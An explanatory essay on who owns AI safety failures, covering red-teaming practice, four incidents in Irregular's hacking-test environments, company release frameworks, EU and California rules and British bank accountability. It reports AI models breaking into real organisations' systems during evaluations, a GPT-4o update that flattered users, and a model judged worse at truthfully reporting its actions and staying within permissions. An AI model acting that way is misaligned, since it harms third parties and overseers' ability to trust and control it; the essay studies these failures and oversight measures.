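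The team that owns the outcome does not have to do all the work. If the repair would take the safeguards team 35 units of effort, the training team could give it 38 units of the credit and keep 52, which is more than the 50 it would gain by making the repair itself. An owner therefore has a reason to find out who can solve the problem with the least effort, while no team has that reason under equal sharing.

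Holmström proved more generally that if the members of a team share everything they produce, and nobody can observe what each contributes, no way of dividing the proceeds gives all of them a reason to work as hard as they should. His remedy was to bring in an outsider who can withhold the reward if the result falls short. Suppose each of the three teams also loses a launch bonus of 15 if the weakness is still there on launch day. A team that expects the others to do nothing now gains 5 by making the fix (30 + 15 − 40). A release manager's threat to block the launch has the same effect, but only if the teams believe it. They probably won't if the manager's own bonus depends on launching.

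The example leaves out people's consciences. An engineer who would give up 15 to protect users also gains 5 by making the fix, even without a bonus or an owner. Many people who work on AI safety are presumably like this. But a company that relies on them has no protection when they are busy or wrongly believe another team has dealt with the problem.

Giving one team all the credit for a repair also creates a new danger. That team gains 90 as soon as the company *believes* the weakness is gone, so it has a strong reason to make a quick patch and close the ticket. Having a separate team do the re-test is therefore more valuable when the repair has a single owner. The two arrangements are compatible as long as owning the repair doesn't include judging it.

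### When shared accountability does better

Corts (2007), in *Teams versus Individual Accountability*, showed that shared accountability is sometimes better than making one person accountable for each task. Like Holmström and Milgrom, he considered jobs with several tasks, some of them badly measured. When people share responsibility for a set of tasks, the employer can judge each person by more measures, which makes it harder to do well by neglecting a task.

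Suppose a developer judges its red-teamer by the number of weaknesses she reports and its engineer by the number he closes. This rewards her for reporting forty versions of the same trick and him for blocking them one at a time, so both would look productive even if the underlying cause remained. If the company instead judged both by the share of new long-conversation attacks that succeed a month after the repair, both would benefit from her explaining to him what the forty versions have in common.

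The drawback is that each of them now depends on the other's work and on luck. A careful engineer could get a poor rating because his partner explained the attack badly. If people dislike that risk, the company has to pay them more or tie less of their pay to the result. Shared accountability therefore works better when the larger problem is that people neglect work that is measured badly. Individual accountability works better when the company can measure each person's work fairly or when sharing would add a lot of risk.

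Joint accountability for "safety" suits two partners who see each other's work every day better than it suits five teams. Each partner can still affect the shared result a good deal, but when there are five teams, each contributes only a small part of it, and a team's share of the credit soon becomes too small to justify the effort of a repair.

### Red-teaming as "the last pass"

Economic models of this kind usually assume that testers report a finding while people can still act on it, and that whoever commissioned the test wants to know the result. The people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China often described work that didn't fit these assumptions. Their red-teaming mostly came late and served as "the last pass", a final check on something the company already wanted to ship.

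In the shared-credit example, delay can make the repair no longer worth making. Suppose it costs 40 in March but 100 a week before launch. Even a team that received all 90 of the credit would then lose 10 by making it. The red-teamer who reports the problem that late also gets blamed for spoiling the launch.

Several participants had felt this pressure.

- A hired tester found a serious flaw in a weather-prediction product, which the team defending it had no means to repair. The leaders had at first liked his team's invented disaster reports and thought of using them to promote the product. They later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.
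- Another hired tester said that by the fifth day of testing, his boss was hinting that the defenders needed to win, because this would save trouble later.
- An engineer tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up, and its early results fell below the standard for release on Apple's App Store. Her colleagues had a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

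Ren and colleagues call this *organisational resistance*, and they describe two less obvious ways in which red-teaming fails. In some organisations, testers did only what a regulator would check. One outside expert tried to make a government chatbot repeat sensitive terms from a list of four to five thousand. An engineer at a shopping platform said her company was content to be the second worst in the industry at following safety rules, as long as it was not the worst.

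In other cases, habit or a manager's instructions narrowed the search. The expert with the list of terms recalled a manager who told the red team to use its imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed those. A team that follows this instruction is likely to miss recurring failures because it doesn't test whether known weaknesses have been fixed.

The red teams also had little power. One government project had six junior red-teamers and seventeen senior engineers. Another red team was four part-time interns. These testers were separate from the builders but not independent of them, because a boss or a client could tell them to stop. Merging the teams would not obviously have helped, since the testers would still have been junior or part-time, and a flaw found just before launch would still have been expensive to fix.

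Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, when changes are easier to make and the testers seem less disruptive. Majumdar and colleagues want it to start before anyone builds anything, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. They also want a dedicated defending team to work alongside the red team until the company retires the system. But testers who spend a year with the builders may begin to think like them.

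The interviews are better evidence of how these pressures work than of how common they are. Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks and then asked them to suggest others, so people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. The accounts of furious leaders come only from testers, and the most dramatic ones came from two hired testers. The products were mostly apps and chatbots for particular uses, which are very different from the most powerful models. The study also did not compare organisations with separate teams to organisations with combined ones, so it cannot show that separation caused these pressures.

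### Red teams with no duty to follow up

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms. In cybersecurity, they write, red teams usually agree on rules with an organisation before attacking it. The red team has to demonstrate each weakness and argue fairly for its severity, and the organisation has to work with the red team on a repair. They also agree in advance on who will tell other affected companies.

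Without such an agreement, a weakness fixed in one model can reappear in another. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it. Sinha and colleagues say Google later released models with the same weakness. They suggest better coordination might have prevented this, but do not show whether the people at Google who could have acted knew about the report.

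Their proposal still leaves follow-up weak. If the red team is not responsible for telling others about a weakness, they ask only that it "consider following up" on the status of the disclosure. The host has a firmer duty to keep the red team informed. With the long-conversation weakness, the red-teamer would hear what happened only if the developer remembered to tell her.

Engineers often cannot fully repair a weakness in an AI model. For these cases, Sinha and colleagues make the more useful suggestion of recording the general class of weakness as well as each specific example. A developer could then close the ticket for a failure in one forty-exchange conversation but leave the entry for long conversations open, so the next red team would know to try them.

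Much of the position paper concerns outsiders who test another organisation's system, but its division of duties would also suit teams inside one company. A red-teamer can follow up on a finding without taking charge of the repair. She needs to know when the engineers think they have fixed the problem, and she needs the right to reopen the finding if her attack still works. Neither gives the builders control over her, so she stays independent.

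### Four incidents in one partner's test environments

Outside evaluators are usually further from the builders than any internal red team. In 2026, several developers found that nobody had properly tested the evaluators' work.

The Israeli company Irregular builds closed environments where developers measure how well their models can hack. Developers switch off a model's usual safeguards for these tests, so the environment has to be isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that some of these environments were open to the internet, although Anthropic's instructions had told the model it had no internet access. The models got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth incident, and SC Media's *Anthropic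 finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names Irregular as the builder of all four evaluations.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real system during a test, and nobody noticed |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first report |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs, stopped its hacking evaluations and found three incidents |
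| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and tried to reach the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its first report |
| August | Anthropic found the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic published the fourth incident |

Anthropic took about seven months to detect the January incident, although it had the transcripts all along. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's July search, but that search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Staff came across them only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

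A live monitor might have caught the January incident in time. According to SC Media, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it before going further. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew of the open connection before July, and nobody had looked at the records that contained a warning, so the later incidents did not happen because someone ignored a known problem. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

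Three other developers had the same problem. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that Irregular called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta learned of its case from Irregular. Google disclosed its case in September. Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* reports that Google's models recognised that they were breaking into a real website and stopped.

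According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular told all four developers in late July. Irregular had therefore already informed Google when a spokesperson declined in August to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. A supplier may owe its clients confidentiality, but the result was that outsiders learned of one fault in four instalments.

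Four developers appeared to be running separate testing programmes, but they shared a supplier, Irregular, and one mistake reached all of them. Sharing a supplier also helped, because when one developer's search exposed the fault, Irregular could tell its other clients. If each developer had built its own environments, a similar mistake at one of them might have stayed hidden for longer.

### What Anthropic's security work missed

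From April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and did not let teams return to their old work until they had met strict criteria. In its account of 31 August, Anthropic says that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The effort had concentrated on Anthropic's own systems, but the open connection was in another organisation's system. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests had ended.

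Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept several conditions.

- The environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the partner lets the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision.
- The partner confirms that the model can actually complete the task, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere.
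- The instructions tell the model what it may and may not touch.
- A monitor watches the whole run, alerts a person if the model leaves the permitted area, and ends the exercise.

Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally and has resumed outside hacking evaluations under them. Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

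Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims so early. The revision attributed more of the problem to Anthropic's own product and less to an environment that a partner had built. Anthropic corrected itself within six weeks, which counts in its favour, but a company in this position has an obvious interest in which explanation is right.

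That is a good reason for someone else to investigate. METR wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to examine the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. How independent such work is depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions.

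### Who should have checked the isolation?

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and says neither company knew about it. It says either company could have tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitored the runs as they happened, or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blames human error and time pressure at his own company, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He says the fix was straightforward and took less than a day.

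A more likely explanation than Holmström's team problem is that each company thought the other had already checked whether the test computer could reach the internet. In Holmström's problem, a team may refuse to spend 40 for a reward of 30, but the effort of this check is tiny compared with the harm of breaking into a stranger's database. Irregular may have assumed its clients knew how it had set up the tests, while Anthropic told its models they had no internet access but had not confirmed this. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they assigned the check to anyone.

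There is a strong case for holding Irregular accountable. It built the environments, it knew how it had connected them, and isolation was the main thing its clients needed from it. One security expert told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test was a matter of "basic control measures".

But Irregular also built the test environments, and it had deadlines to meet and clients waiting. A testing company shouldn't be the only judge of its own environment, for the same reasons that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own model. The developer chose to remove the safeguards, knew better than anyone how capable the model was, and could have refused to start the test. So Irregular should have tested the isolation when it set up each environment, and the developer should have tested it again before loading the model.

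A second check helps only if the second company tests the environment itself. If the developer and Irregular would each miss an open connection 10% of the time, and they test independently, both would miss it 1% of the time, but the rate stays at 10% if the developer only reads Irregular's statement that the environment is closed. Anthropic's new conditions apply mainly to its partners, so the partner that builds an environment may also be the one that verifies it. Anthropic promised in July to do more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers, which could provide the second check, but it has not published what that work involves.

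Isolating a model from the internet will not always be the right way to test it. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute both argue that measuring some hacking abilities properly may require controlled internet access. The institute also had an incident, in a test where it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Someone has to watch such tests and be able to stop them, and the two companies have to agree beforehand who that is.

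Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible rule for making repairs, because two companies that both follow it will at worst duplicate an easy check. It works less well for deciding who has to answer for what happened, because it lets the supplier, Irregular, stay in the background. In August, Irregular co-founder Lahav published an 11,000-word essay that, according to Bloomberg, did not explain what had gone wrong in the tests. The company's other founder told Globes that it had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. If he is right, the developers still think they need Irregular, so it is even more important that they check its environments themselves.

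## Named owners and the release decision

Anthropic has promised to make repairs as if it alone were responsible, but somebody still has to have the job of making them. The best public evidence of who that might be is in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which describe how the companies decide whether a model is safe enough to release. These frameworks cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so they leave out many ordinary failures.

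### Who can approve or stop a release

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company | In-house experts, who draft a risk report | Staff who assess the remaining risk |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
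| Who else can stop it | A committee of the board, which can delay a release | The board and an independent trust, but only in some cases | The framework names nobody |
| Who deals with a failure after release | Response teams, under an incident plan | The officer oversees the policy, but nobody owns each failure | The same unnamed function reviews major changes to the safety argument |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. OpenAI explained at the time that the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then judges how much risk remains. According to OpenAI (2025), a board committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns. The powers to recommend, decide and delay all belong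 to groups, so the framework does not identify one person who has to answer for a release.

OpenAI added to these rules in 2026 but did not replace them, though eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which allows for some that the group never sees. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT Home's summary of OpenAI's announcement. In June, the on-call staff could apparently only advise on whether to stop an evaluation, so it matters who now has the authority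 to give that order.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers failures after release. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, monitors, employees and users can all flag an incident, and response teams then contain it and look for its root cause. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, and OpenAI OpCo LLC for compliance in California. A regulator can therefore identify the responsible company, but a red-teamer whose finding hasn't been fixed needs to know which colleague is responsible for it.

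Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, comes closest to naming an owner. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant releases, makes sure the policy gets enough resources and receives reports of staff breaking it. The officer and the chief executive decide together, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that rival models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve.

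According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite limits the commitment to delay to particular situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over competitors. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Together, these changes weakened a rule that could have stopped Anthropic automatically, but gave people outside management more say over who checks its reasoning.

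After a release, Anthropic has to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described, usually in its next risk report, which comes out every three to six months. Having the officer own the whole policy is useful, but following one weakness to a verified fix is a different job. The long-conversation weakness might never reach the officer if it concerned a topic below the policy's threshold for catastrophe.

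Google's rules are the vaguest about who is responsible. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google can publicly release a model that has reached one of the listed danger levels only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The April 2026 version added a lower set of danger levels, to catch significant risks earlier, and a section on governance. In that section, Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated", but doesn't say who has which responsibility. frontierrisk calls the section thin in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

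Other documents provide some of the missing information. Google says its Launch Review forum approves model releases, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs of a council that evaluates the company's research and projects. The public therefore knows who leads the council, but not who leads the forum that approves releases. Google's process for handling later failures is more promising. If monitoring leads to a material change in a model's *safety case* (the structured argument that it is safe enough), staff must submit the change to the governance function. The people who accepted a risk would then learn that their reasons no longer hold.

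All three companies also allow themselves to consider what competitors have released. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Google counts the weaker safeguards on other companies' models as a reason to think its own release adds little danger. Any executive can use this argument as an excuse, so Anthropic's requirement that two other bodies approve it is an advantage.

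### The update that flattered its users

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's unusually frank account of a release decision that went wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

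Before the launch, the OpenAI staff who ran the measured tests had good results, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk with each model before it ships, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

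OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched. By 27 April, it could see something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. The next day, it began restoring the previous version. It later said that launching had been the wrong decision.

The measured tests deserved less weight than OpenAI gave them, because none of them looked for flattery. The users' approval was even worse evidence, since people tend to like being flattered. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates make a model flatter its users, and the measured tests miss all of them. Users like 90% of the flattering updates and 70% of the sound ones. Expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flattering updates and 10% of the sound ones, whether or not users like them.

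| Updates that remain | Flattering | Sound | Share that flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass the measured tests | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Users also like them | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| Expert testers also feel uneasy | 54 | 63 | 46% |

With these invented numbers, the users' approval slightly *raises* the chance that something is wrong, and the testers' unease raises it to almost one in two. The testers' opinion was the only evidence closely related to the fault, although it seemed weak because they could not express it as a score.

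The fault's origin also made it hard to assign responsibility. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded early on that together these changes had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Each change could have had a careful owner without anyone being responsible for their combined effect.

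Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. It also promised that somebody would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. However, OpenAI's account uses "we" for the decision to launch, so readers cannot tell who weighed the testers' unease against the numbers.

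In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons that this new rule would cover. The model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done and at doing only what it had permission to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*.

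The cancellation is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now block a launch at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that testers' unease can, because GPT-6.1 Astra had also performed poorly on measured tests of alignment. Its predecessor was less than a month old, so skipping a release probably hurt OpenAI less than usual.

### What the law requires companies to assign

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) separates kinds of responsibility more fully than any of the three companies' frameworks. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. For the most serious risks, which the code calls systemic, a signatory divides responsibility into four parts.

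| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages its risks | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The head of research or the head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or product |
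| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole arrangement works | Internal auditors or an outside assessor |

This is close to the three lines model that banks use. Its most useful feature is that the owner also manages the response to serious incidents, so ownership continues after launch. The owner should also run the work that creates the risk. The arrangement Chen reported at OpenAI, with one executive in charge of both research and safety, would fit the ownership role, but another executive would then have to do the monitoring.

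METR (2025) offers companies a template that follows the code, with headings for responsibilities, resources, a healthy risk culture and readiness for serious incidents. A company could easily fill in such a template and still spread ownership across five department heads. Fines under the AI Act also fall on the company rather than on the executive who owned the risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they govern safety work internally and respond to critical incidents. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

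SB 53 does not require a named owner, but it does give employees a way to follow up on a warning. Large developers must let employees report certain dangers anonymously and must give whoever made the report a monthly update on the investigation. They must also share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, which would make it harder for an executive to claim that a warning never arrived.

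But the law sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Neither the GPT-4o update nor the invented injury in June would likely qualify. The law therefore leaves it to the company to handle most failures that recur in ordinary use, unless another law covers them.

### Auditors cannot own the repair

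In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access, and the leaders of several large AI developers signed a White House accord on independent auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that these commitments are voluntary and that the companies still largely control what outsiders see, investigate and publish.

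The evaluator's financial ties to the company are another problem. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator under this plan is Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* at least cover the right subjects, including disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

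Even a fully independent auditor would provide only what the EU code calls assurance. It could discover that a finding from March was still open in May and that nobody had agreed to deal with it. If the auditor then took charge of the repair, it would be judging its own work at the next audit. An auditor's report is most useful when it goes to a named executive who has to reply by a set date.

### What happened when British banks named their managers

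Britain has tried naming owners on a large scale. After the 2008 financial crisis, the parliamentary commission that criticised banks' three lines of defence also complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It proposed making banks assign their most important responsibilities to named people. The resulting Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016.

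It works as follows.

1. A regulator must approve each person who takes a senior management role.
2. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map that shows how they all fit together.
3. A manager who takes over a role should receive the information needed to do it, including known problems.
4. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only by showing that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

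The map could show that no manager is responsible for a problem while there is still time to prevent a failure. At an AI developer, it might show that one executive owns training and another owns filters, but that nobody owns the weaknesses either team could fix. The third step would help after a reorganisation, when a new executive might not otherwise learn that a weakness had already come back twice.

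The fourth step was originally stricter. Parliament first decided to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but reversed this before it applied to anyone. The final version fits the ordinary conditions for blame better, since it depends on what a manager could have known and done.

The clearest example for AI companies is TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. TSB had relied on Sabis, a supplier in the same banking group. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised Sabis properly, including getting enough assurance that Sabis was ready.

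A similar rule would have been useful after the incidents in Irregular's test environments, because someone at each developer would have had to explain why they accepted a supplier's assurance that a test was closed to the internet. But the TSB case took five years, and the bank paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much as its executive did, so the rule may deter individuals mainly through the risk to their reputation.

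The evidence on the regime's wider effects is favourable but weak. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) found that about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But the firms were answering their own supervisor about its own policy, there was no comparison group, and banks had other reasons to become more careful after the crisis. The survey suggests that managers pay attention to their statements of responsibilities, but it cannot show how many failures this prevented. The regime also creates a lot of paperwork, and in 2025 the government proposed to halve the burden.

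### When having to answer for a decision improves it

Managers who know they will have to explain a decision might think harder about it or only prepare better excuses. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the psychological research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that the effect depends on the kind of accountability. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in the result.

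People tend to agree with an audience when they know what it wants, and to defend what they did once they have committed themselves. A release manager who knows that the chief executive wants to launch in May, and who hears about the open findings a week before, is subject to both tendencies. Naming him as the owner would give him more reason to please the chief executive. A company could do better by naming him in January and telling him that a board committee will question him about how he handled the findings, whether or not he approves the launch.

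People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (*process accountability*) or for how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, had business students invest in one of two products, told them that their choice had done badly, and asked them to divide more money between the two. Students who expected a review of how they decided were less inclined to keep backing their first choice than students who expected a review of the results.

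Outcomes also depend on luck. An executive who releases four models, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure, has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of having no serious failures. If none occur, her outcomes look as good as those of a colleague whose models were far safer. Reviewing how each of them made release decisions could reveal the difference on the first release.

But holding people accountable for outcomes sometimes works better than holding them accountable for process. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their methods were better at sharing knowledge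 that helped others. Combining the two kinds of accountability kept some of both advantages.

Forecasters make many predictions and soon learn whether they were right. People who decide on releases get much less of this feedback about catastrophes, so an AI company should probably judge those decisions mainly by how they were made. Recurring failures are more common and easier to count, so an owner could fairly answer for the share of known weaknesses that came back in the next model, as well as for how she tried to prevent their return.

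About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside policy review that focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This is weaker than the process accountability that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. A reviewer can confirm that the officer received the risk report and approved it on time without asking whether the reasons for approving it were good. Other external reviews do examine Anthropic's reasoning, but the policy requires them only in certain cases.

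### When the owner is a scapegoat

An owner can be the wrong person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

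One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but it appeared closed because a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. An AI company can mislead a release manager in the same way if its tracker marks a finding "fixed" as soon as an engineer delivers a patch. If he approves the release and someone gets hurt, the failure is easier to trace to him, because he signed the form, than to the people who designed the tracker.

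This objection applies strongly to naming a junior employee after a failure, or naming one in advance with no power to act, but much less to naming an owner who can delay the launch, get engineers' time and demand a re-test. United States aviation regulators require an airline to identify an "accountable executive" who controls the money and staff for its operations and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. An AI company could check whether each owner has similar authority by asking what she could have done in the last week before launch if everyone else had disagreed with her. If she could only have sent another message, she is a coordinator and somebody else is the real owner.

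The British rule about reasonable steps gives an owner a second protection. A release manager who opened the red-teamer's record, asked for a re-test and received a false result would have a good defence. But managers may abuse this protection by collecting emails and signatures to prove that they took reasonable steps while the weakness stays in the model.

### When blame drives problems underground

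An owner who fears blame for open findings has a reason to hide them, like the engineers in the "liars' club". *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found a subtler form of this problem in eight hospital units. Units with better leadership and relationships had more recorded medication errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to admit them.

Concealing findings can make a company look safer when safety is measured by the share of findings fixed. Suppose its staff record 40 findings before a release and fix 20 of them. The company then names an owner for every finding and punishes missed deadlines, so staff record only 20 findings and fix 16. The share fixed rises from 50% to 80%, but the released model has four more weaknesses than before.

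Aviation has a partial remedy in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and others can report their own mistakes confidentially, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Where it applies, the threat of punishment gives people a reason to report their mistakes promptly.

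An AI company could similarly make it safe to report a weakness and discourage people from hiding or ignoring one, for instance by preventing owners from deleting findings. Anthropic's policy does part of this. Staff can report breaches anonymously, to more than one possible recipient, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be on the board.

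Britain's regime has also punished a senior manager for threatening this kind of openness. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. So holding named people accountable can protect those who report problems, as long as the rules make suppressing a warning an offence in itself.

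### Robinson's argument that culture matters more

The most serious challenge to these rules comes from David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches before resigning in October 2026. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Robinson argued that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture.

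Robinson thinks AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and careful planning that an ordinary human mistake cannot lead to disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. He called for companies to use expertise from such fields, and for new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching.

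His argument applies to named owners. A company that cares mainly about launching will choose an owner who rarely says no, and no rule about who signs off can prevent that. The executives who reportedly told two OpenAI employees that tests had to move as quickly as possible already had the authority to slow down. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its rules and formal structure explain only part of what it does.

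Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and added that safety practices that worked a year earlier are no longer enough for the newest models. Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson about culture because people determined to get around a rule usually can, but he thinks companies also need rules and laws. He also doubts that an airport's culture would be enough for systems far more capable than today's.

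The industries that Robinson admires combine a safety culture with named responsibility. An airline has an accountable executive, and on every flight one pilot has final authority over the aircraft. Their safety cultures depend partly on these roles, because a worried mechanic knows whom to tell and that person cannot pass the problem on. Rules can also support culture directly. Signatories to the EU code agree to promote a healthy attitude to risk, for instance by making sure staff can challenge decisions, though an inspector can much more easily check an organisation chart than whether people feel free to speak.

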